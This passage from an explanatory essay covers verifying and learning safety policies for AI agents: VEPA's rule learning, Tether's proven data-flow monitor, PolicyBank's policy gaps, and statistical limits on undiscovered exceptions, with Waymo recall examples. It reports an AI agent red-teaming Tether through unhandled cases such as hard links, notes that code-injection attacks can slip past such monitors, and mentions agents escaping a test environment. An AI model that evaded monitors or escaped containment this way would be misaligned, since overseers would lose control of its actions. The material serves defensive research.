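4. A stronger language model proposes *patches*, which add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. It may try up to 30 per update.
5. A program without a language model rejects any policy that contains a malformed rule or a conflict.
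6. The system scores the remaining policies on past failures and past successes, and picks one.
7. Each rule in that policy takes effect only when enough past cases support it.

A rule that allows sending whenever the sensitivity is "not confidential" also allows it when the sensitivity is "unknown", unless the rule explicitly excludes that value. This is the same missing-label problem as in version 0.

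Two rules *conflict* if they give opposite decisions and some possible event satisfies both. The fields have finitely many values, so the program can check for conflicts over all possible events, including those nobody has seen. Rules have no priorities, so if one rule forbids sending confidential data to outsiders, a new rule that allows sending it to an outside auditor conflicts with the old one. The program rejects the pair and gives the model an event that satisfies both. The model then has to write the exception into the old rule.

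VEPA's regression test is weaker than *Agenra*'s certificates, which exclude any loss of an old workflow. The test measures how well a candidate policy does on cases that the old policy decided correctly, but a loss there doesn't disqualify the candidate. VEPA scores each candidate on repairing failures and on preserving old successes, then chooses the candidate whose lower score is highest. For example, a policy with 0.9 for repairs and 0.8 for old successes beats one with 0.7 for repairs and 1.0 for old successes. In the experiments, 3.8% of a set of previously correct decisions became wrong under VEPA, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% under the four other learning methods.

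### How much evidence a new rule needs

VEPA treats a rule's error rate q, the share of events under the rule that it decides wrongly, as an unknown number between 0 and 1. Before any evidence, every value is equally likely. After s cases that agree with the rule and c that contradict it, the probabilities for q follow a Beta(1 + c, 1 + s) distribution. If no case contradicts the rule, there is a simple formula:

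> P(q ≤ u) = 1 − (1 − u)^(s+1)

Setting this probability to 95% and solving for u gives an upper bound on the error rate:

> u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(s+1))

With 20 agreeing cases, u = 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or about 13%. With 100, it is about 3%.

VEPA's default is less strict than this. A rule takes effect when the *median* of the distribution is at most 5%, so the true error rate is about as likely to be above the median as below it. Replacing 0.05 with 0.5 in the formula gives the median:

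| Agreeing cases, none against | Median error rate | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 4.8% | 19.3% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 13.3% |
| 58 | 1.2% | just under 5% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Thirteen agreeing cases are enough to activate a rule, although there is still a 49% probability that it is wrong more than 5% of the time. Requiring a 95% probability that the rule is wrong less than 5% of the time would take 58 agreeing cases. One contradicting case raises the default requirement from 13 agreeing cases to about 32, and two raise it to about 51.

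Even these figures may be optimistic. The cases counted in a rule's favour can include those that led the model to propose it, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse can make the evidence look better than it is. The bound also applies at one moment, but the system repeats the test after every round. Finally, the bound assumes that future events resemble past ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to make them differ.

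The threshold also delays repairs. Suppose VEPA has a well-supported rule that allows unlabelled files, and the list of home addresses is the first case against it. If the vocabulary has a value for personal data, the model can narrow the old rule to exclude such files and add a rule that refuses them. The narrowed rule keeps its supporting cases and stays active. The new rule has only one supporting case, so it needs 12 more before it becomes active. Until then, the policy abstains on files with personal data, and their safety depends on whatever handles abstentions.

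A company can avoid this delay by setting a looser error limit for rules that refuse actions and keeping the stricter limit for rules that allow them. After one agreeing case the median error rate is 29%, so a 30% limit for refusals would make the new block take effect immediately. However, if the vocabulary has no value for personal data, VEPA can't express the exception until someone adds one.

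### VEPA's results and guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on recorded agent runs from three benchmarks. By the last round, its active rules covered about 80%, 89% and 88% of new events. The researchers scored decisions by macro-averaged F1, which weights allowing and refusing equally and reaches 1 when there are no errors. For covered events, VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.02 and 0.09 above the best alternative.

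They also mixed the three benchmarks into one stream and compared VEPA with AGrail and LiSA, two systems that store their lessons as text for a language model to interpret:

| Test on the mixed stream | VEPA | AGrail | LiSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback on half of the events | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| The same, with 10% of the feedback reversed | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Feedback on 5% of the events | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

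VEPA's lead over LiSA shrank in a longer test. After 30 rounds, VEPA scored 0.85 and LiSA 0.81. VEPA's score varied with the order of events, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

A score of 0.86 on a roughly balanced set of cases means about one decision in seven was wrong. That error rate is well above the 5% median each rule had to meet. Part of the difference may come from early rounds, which count towards the score, but the difference is also consistent with the reuse of evidence.

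Removing the checking program lowered F1 by 0.13. Keeping only the newest candidate policy, instead of an archive of good ones, lowered it by 0.04, and activating every rule immediately lowered it by 0.03. This last figure probably understates the value of waiting for evidence, because the test counted every abstention as an error and so favored policies that cover more events.

For a given typed event, VEPA guarantees that the active rules are well-formed, that they don't contradict each other and that the same rules always give the same decision. It also guarantees that each active rule met the evidence threshold. It does not guarantee that any decision is correct. A policy whose only rule allows sending confidential data to outsiders is well-formed, free of conflicts and consistent, but wrong. The guarantees also don't cover the language model that fills in the eight fields, or any judge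 that handles the events on which the policy abstains.

### Proofs about every possible run

Tether, from November 2026, guarantees outcomes instead. It protects agents that run terminal commands, whose text may not reveal what they do. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and records its calls to the operating system. It infers actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload" from these records, and lets the command's effects become real only if the policy permits every action.

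Each file has a confidentiality label: Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. The label stays with the contents when they are copied. If the agent uploads a public report, copies a sensitive inventory over it and runs the same upload command again, Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second.

Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules and proved seven properties of it in Lean for runs of any length. One property is that no Secret label ever reaches the agent's *context*, the information it is working with. The proof is by induction:

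1. At the start, the label of the context is at most Sensitive.
2. Only reading a resource or receiving data from the network changes this label. The new label is the higher of the old one and the source's.
3. The policy denies both actions if the source is Secret.
4. So after any permitted action, the label is still at most Sensitive.

The theorem holds for every initial assignment of labels to files, so when someone discovers that a file should be Secret, they can change its label without a new proof. They can also impose an emergency block as a *required* policy, and a Lean proof shows that no other rule can override it. The seven properties still hold under such a block because it only removes possible runs.

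Relabelling data does not relabel existing copies, though, because Tether copies a label when it copies the contents. If the agent duplicated the list of home addresses while it was still labelled Public, the duplicate stays Public after someone corrects the original. The company would have to trace the copies, just as it has to trace the files it already sent.

In tests on two benchmarks of realistic coding tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and flagged 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Seventeen of those false alarms came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents. The tests included only runs whose actions Tether can model, and Sistla and colleagues had refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. A new environment would therefore probably produce more errors. Monitors of this kind cannot stop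 an attack that follows the rules about data flow and access, such as writing malicious code into a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

The Lean proofs cover the inferred actions, but no proof shows that Tether infers them correctly from the system calls. The researchers tested this step with randomly generated workflows and with an AI agent that tried to get around the monitor. The tests exposed exceptions that the step didn't handle, including one involving hard links (second names for the same file). The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the researchers closed these gaps.

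VEPA and Tether could complement each other. When Sistla and colleagues developed their policy, a language model proposed revisions, and they accepted a final version only when all seven properties held. The same loop could run after deployment, so a patch would have to pass both a proof and a conflict check. That would prevent a patch from breaking a stated property, but someone would still have to notice if the properties were incomplete.

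### The policy people wrote and the one they meant

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, define that incompleteness precisely. Let the *specified policy* π_spec permit or deny each action a in each situation σ according to the written rules, and let the *required policy* π_req do so according to what the organisation really needs. The *policy gap* is the set of cases where they differ:

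> Gap = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

A proof about the specified policy applies to the required policy only where the two agree. Version 4 permits every request for an unlabelled list of home addresses, which the company should deny. Version 2 made the opposite error with the auditor's files, denying something the company should have permitted.

Choi and colleagues looked for such gaps in a benchmark of customer-service tasks. One shop's policy allowed exchanges only for a different version of the same product, with no exception for defective goods, so an agent that followed it refused to replace a broken chair with an identical one. Better reasoning wouldn't have helped, because the agent applied the policy correctly.

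PolicyBank stores an agent's interpretation of the policy separately for each thing its tools can do. After each test conversation, a language model reads the transcript and a developer's feedback and revises the interpretation. The first revision can be too broad. Under one airline's policy, insured customers were entitled to a refund if they cancelled for health or weather reasons, and feedback showed that the airline meant to cover other reasons too. The revised interpretation then permitted a refund for a customer who had chosen not to travel. The model separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones only after that second failure.

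On 21 airline tasks built around such gaps, an agent using the model Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 1% of attempts without PolicyBank, 74% with it, and 90% when people wrote the correct clarification themselves. The 74% result depended on developers explaining what the agent should have done. With only a pass or fail signal, the agent succeeded in 31% of attempts and never solved the same task on all four tries, because the signal doesn't identify which clause of the policy is wrong.

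## Can anyone estimate how many exceptions remain undiscovered?

In the PolicyBank tests, the researchers already knew where the written policy differed from the required one. The company with the file-sending agent doesn't know this about version 4, but it still has to decide whether to leave the agent running. It would help to know how many exceptions are missing, or at least how often a request will run into one. Statistics can sometimes be used to estimate that frequency, but rarely the number of missing exceptions.

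### Adding probabilities to a proof

By the theorem for version 4, no harm occurs as long as the situation is within the guarantee's scope and the model is right about it. Being right means that the labels are correct, the agent follows the rules, and the file contains no harmful content of an unlisted kind. So if a request does harm, either the situation was outside the scope, or it was inside and the model was wrong about it. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

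> P(harm) ≤ P(outside the scope) + P(inside the scope, but the model is wrong)

This holds whether or not the two are related. The proof shows that the chance of harm inside the scope is zero when the model is right, so that term doesn't appear.

Suppose 0.12% of requests fall outside the scope and the model is wrong about another 0.03%. Then at most 0.15% of requests lead to a harmful send, or up to three a day for an agent that handles 2,000 requests daily. The true figure may be much lower, since many unforeseen requests are harmless and the agent may refuse some of the harmful ones.

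The company can't improve this bound by narrowing the scope. If it excludes files with passwords, their probability moves from one term of the sum to the other, and the total stays the same or goes up.

### How often something new turns up

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a previously unseen kind, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good-Turing estimate* is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If the company sorts 10,000 requests into kinds of situation and 12 kinds turn up exactly once, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

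This works because one more request would make 10,001, and if their order carries no information, each is equally likely to come last. The last request is of a new kind exactly when no other request is of the same kind. So the chance that the next request is of a new kind is the expected number of kinds that appear once among all 10,001, divided by 10,001. The count from the first 10,000 requests is a good estimate of that expected number, though a count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16.

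If the scope consists of the kinds of situation that the company has already reviewed, the chance that a request falls outside it is an estimated 0.12%. But the company can't infer from this how many kinds are left to find. The same count could easily have come from 12 more kinds, each making up one request in 10,000, or from 1,200 more, each making up one in a million.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind. If the company had sorted requested files only by the features in version 0, it would have had two kinds, confidential and not confidential. Each would have turned up many times, so the estimate would have been zero even during the weeks when the agent was sending out the setup notes.

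### A clean record

To estimate how often the model is wrong within the scope, employees could pick 10,000 requests at random, read the files and check the labels. Suppose they find no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

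Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because for n clean trials the bound is about 3/n (−ln 0.05 ≈ 3). VEPA's evidence threshold is based on almost the same calculation. Adding 0.03% to the Good-Turing figure gives the 0.15% above. This is a rough estimate, not a firm upper limit, because the Good-Turing figure could be too low.

The proof makes this check more useful because harm within the proof's scope requires a wrong assumption. Employees can test the assumptions on files that the agent hasn't sent yet, instead of waiting for leaks. But the check can miss mistakes that employees don't think to look for. An employee who looked for missing confidential labels and never thought about passwords would have approved the setup notes every time.

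A failure-free record also justifies less confidence in the future than people might expect. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, cite a result by Littlewood and Strigini for a program that has run for time T₀ without failing. If all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the program survives a further time t is T₀/(T₀ + t). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the program has only a 50% chance of surviving another 10,000 hours and about a 9% chance of surviving another 100,000.

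### The worst that N faults can do

The rule of three doesn't apply to an agent that fails, gets a new exception and keeps running. Bishop and Bloomfield derived a bound for that case, which depends on the number of faults N that the system started with, but not on how often each one causes a failure. For the company, a fault is a missing exception.

1. Suppose a fault causes failures at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it causes none in t hours is e^(−λt).
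2. As soon as it causes a failure, someone repairs it. It therefore adds to the future failure rate only if it has caused none so far, and its expected contribution is λe^(−λt).
3. The derivative of this with respect to λ is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. This is the worst rate a fault can have.
4. At that rate, the contribution is 1/(et), where e is about 2.718.
5. N faults together therefore contribute at most N/(et).

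With 10 faults and 10,000 hours of operation, the bound is 10/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.00037 failures per hour. That is one failure every 2,700 hours or so. The worst rate lies in the middle because people find frequent faults early and rare ones do little damage:

| Rate of one fault | Chance that it survives 10,000 hours | Expected failures per million hours afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
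| 1 per 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 90% | 9 |
| 1 per million hours | 99% | 1 |

The bound is pessimistic because real faults are unlikely to all have the worst-case failure rate. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the rates follow a log-normal distribution.

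Even so, reliability grows slowly. A system that started with 10 faults may need about 37 years of operation and repair to have a 90% chance of a year without failure. By contrast, a system with a 90% chance of having no faults has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs. A proof that the agent's code follows the rules could justify such confidence about programming faults, but not about missing exceptions.

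The derivation assumes that each fault causes failures at a constant rate, that repairing one fault doesn't affect the others, and that each fault is successfully repaired after its first failure. If each fault causes d failures before someone fixes it, the bound becomes Nd/(et). In the example, d = 3 gives a bound of 0.0011 failures per hour. Bishop and Bloomfield prove that when N is uncertain, using its expected value is safe. But the company would still need some basis for that expected value, and N is the number it wanted to find out.

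### When the common surprises are gone

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that the number of undiscovered exceptions may be enormous. In a set of slides, he compares two imaginary cars (Koopman, 2018). Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles, with engineers fixing whatever they see. The last two rows below apply Bishop and Bloomfield's formulas to the same cars.

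| | Car A | Car B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | once per 100 million miles | once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in testing | all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Expected rate of surprises after the fixes | one per 22 billion miles | one per 1.01 million miles |
| Upper bound on that rate, N/(et) | one per 27 million miles | one per 27,000 miles |

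Testing makes car A about 22,000 times safer and car B almost no safer, although nobody could have told them apart by their initial failure rates. The bound is correct for both cars but much too pessimistic. Anyone who wrongly assumed that car B had only 100 kinds of surprise would get a false bound.

Car B's surprises are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that each is so rare that it will probably never come up in testing, but together they make up most of the risk. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such surprises could make it impossible to make a car safe just by driving it and fixing each failure. At the time this was a hypothesis. Engineers can test it by repeating the Good-Turing estimate as the miles add up. The estimate soon drops towards zero for a car like A but hardly changes for a car like B.

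Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, is more definite and considers the number of rare cases infinite for practical purposes. Many are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. The car has encountered poles, people and stop signs thousands of times. The auditor's exception was similar because confidential files and auditors were both familiar, and only the combination needed a new rule.

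### Exceptions found in driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis provide an unusually public record of exceptions discovered after deployment, because the company reports safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports show how well the statistical assumptions hold in practice, although they don't concern systems with a safety proof. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026.

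| Recall | Vehicles | Unforeseen case | Known incidents | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Chains, gates and similar barriers | 16 collisions in two years, no injuries | New software, finished December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on before a stopped school bus has switched off its lights or folded its stop arm | 12 citations, no collisions | New software, finished November 2025 |
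| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | One car, with nobody inside | Interim: no driving where and when the flood risk is high |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | 13 entries in April and May | New software, finished June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | 11 since 1 October, no collisions or injuries | Interim: no freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Police directing traffic by hand | One collision | New software, finished 6 November 2026 |

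The barrier figures come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and the flood figures from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). After the flood, Waymo at first narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation", much as it could narrow the scope of a guarantee, without adding any new capability to the cars. The police recall followed a crash. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer.

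**Independent draws.** The construction-zone incidents came in clusters. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars that run the same software and meet the same roadworks tend to make the same mistake, so these 13 incidents are closer to three independent observations. Clean records can mislead for the same reason. If most of the file-sending agent's 10,000 clean requests were for the same hundred files, the rule of three would support a bound closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

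**A stable environment.** The school bus fault didn't exist until Waymo changed the software, so no number of earlier miles could have revealed it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars already had a feature for not holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, which made one rule override another. Cars that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

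Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that every software update, and every change in where and how the cars drive, may invalidate previous experience. For an event that had never occurred in 270 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one per 90 million miles. If only the last 5 million miles used the current software and the earlier miles are excluded, the bound rises to one per 1.7 million.

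The roads also changed, as Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Engineers can correct for a difference between testing and actual use if they know what it is, and *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, by Bishop and Povyakalo, gives a method. The correction requires knowing which classes of demand have become more common, so it doesn't help with a class that nobody has listed.

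**Perfect repair.** In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's repair for school bus violations had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

The freeway repair also failed. Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving on the 25th. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That week another car appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the state stresses that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then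 stopped freeway driving in its other markets. At the end of November, it was still working on a repair.

The June update may still have made the cars safer on freeways, but we can't tell without knowing how many freeway miles they drove before and after it, and the recall reports don't give those figures. In Bishop and Bloomfield's terms, d is greater than 1, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. Koopman speculates that when a car learns to drive end to end from examples, it can be hard to work out which new examples would remove an unwanted behavior.

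An estimate requires a known number of faults, but the failure in closed lanes in November could be a new exception or the June construction-zone problem, inadequately repaired. Both N and a Good-Turing count depend on which it is. We can't count recalls instead, because one recall can cover several faults and companies also fix problems without a recall. The cars also keep meeting new conditions. Waymo operates in 15 cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and Koopman expects more cars, miles and cities to turn up more rare cases.

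A long list of exceptions doesn't necessarily mean a lot of harm, though. Waymo calculated that in the same 270 million miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Crashes are much easier to count than undiscovered exceptions, so we can estimate a car's overall risk fairly well without knowing which exception will turn up next. The company with the file-sending agent has a harder time estimating its risk, because a leaked password, unlike a crash, may go unnoticed for months.

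### People who look for gaps

All three estimators depend on how often situations come up in ordinary use, but an attacker doesn't pick requests at random. Suppose one request in a million falls into some gap in version 4. At 2,000 requests a day, that would happen by chance about once every 500 days. Someone who knows about the gap can use it today, and can do so repeatedly.

Each estimator fails when an attacker chooses the requests. The shuffling argument behind Good-Turing fails because the attacker's request doesn't come from the same pile as the others. Ten thousand clean requests from employees don't limit what a stranger will ask for. In Bishop and Bloomfield's derivation, an attack raises λ for whichever fault the attacker has found. Years of operation and repair remove the frequent faults and leave the rare ones, which barely matter in the formula but which an attacker can still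 find. After a billion miles of testing, car B would have about 99,000 of these rare faults.

The theorem for version 4 doesn't have this weakness because it covers every permitted input, regardless of who chose it or why. An attacker therefore has to go outside the theorem's scope or find a case where the model is wrong, much as the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment did.

Researchers can measure how hard the gaps are to find by having people or AI agents look for them, as Sistla and colleagues did for Tether. But if an agent stops finding gaps, that result applies only to that agent, with the time and tools it had, and a stronger one might still find more.
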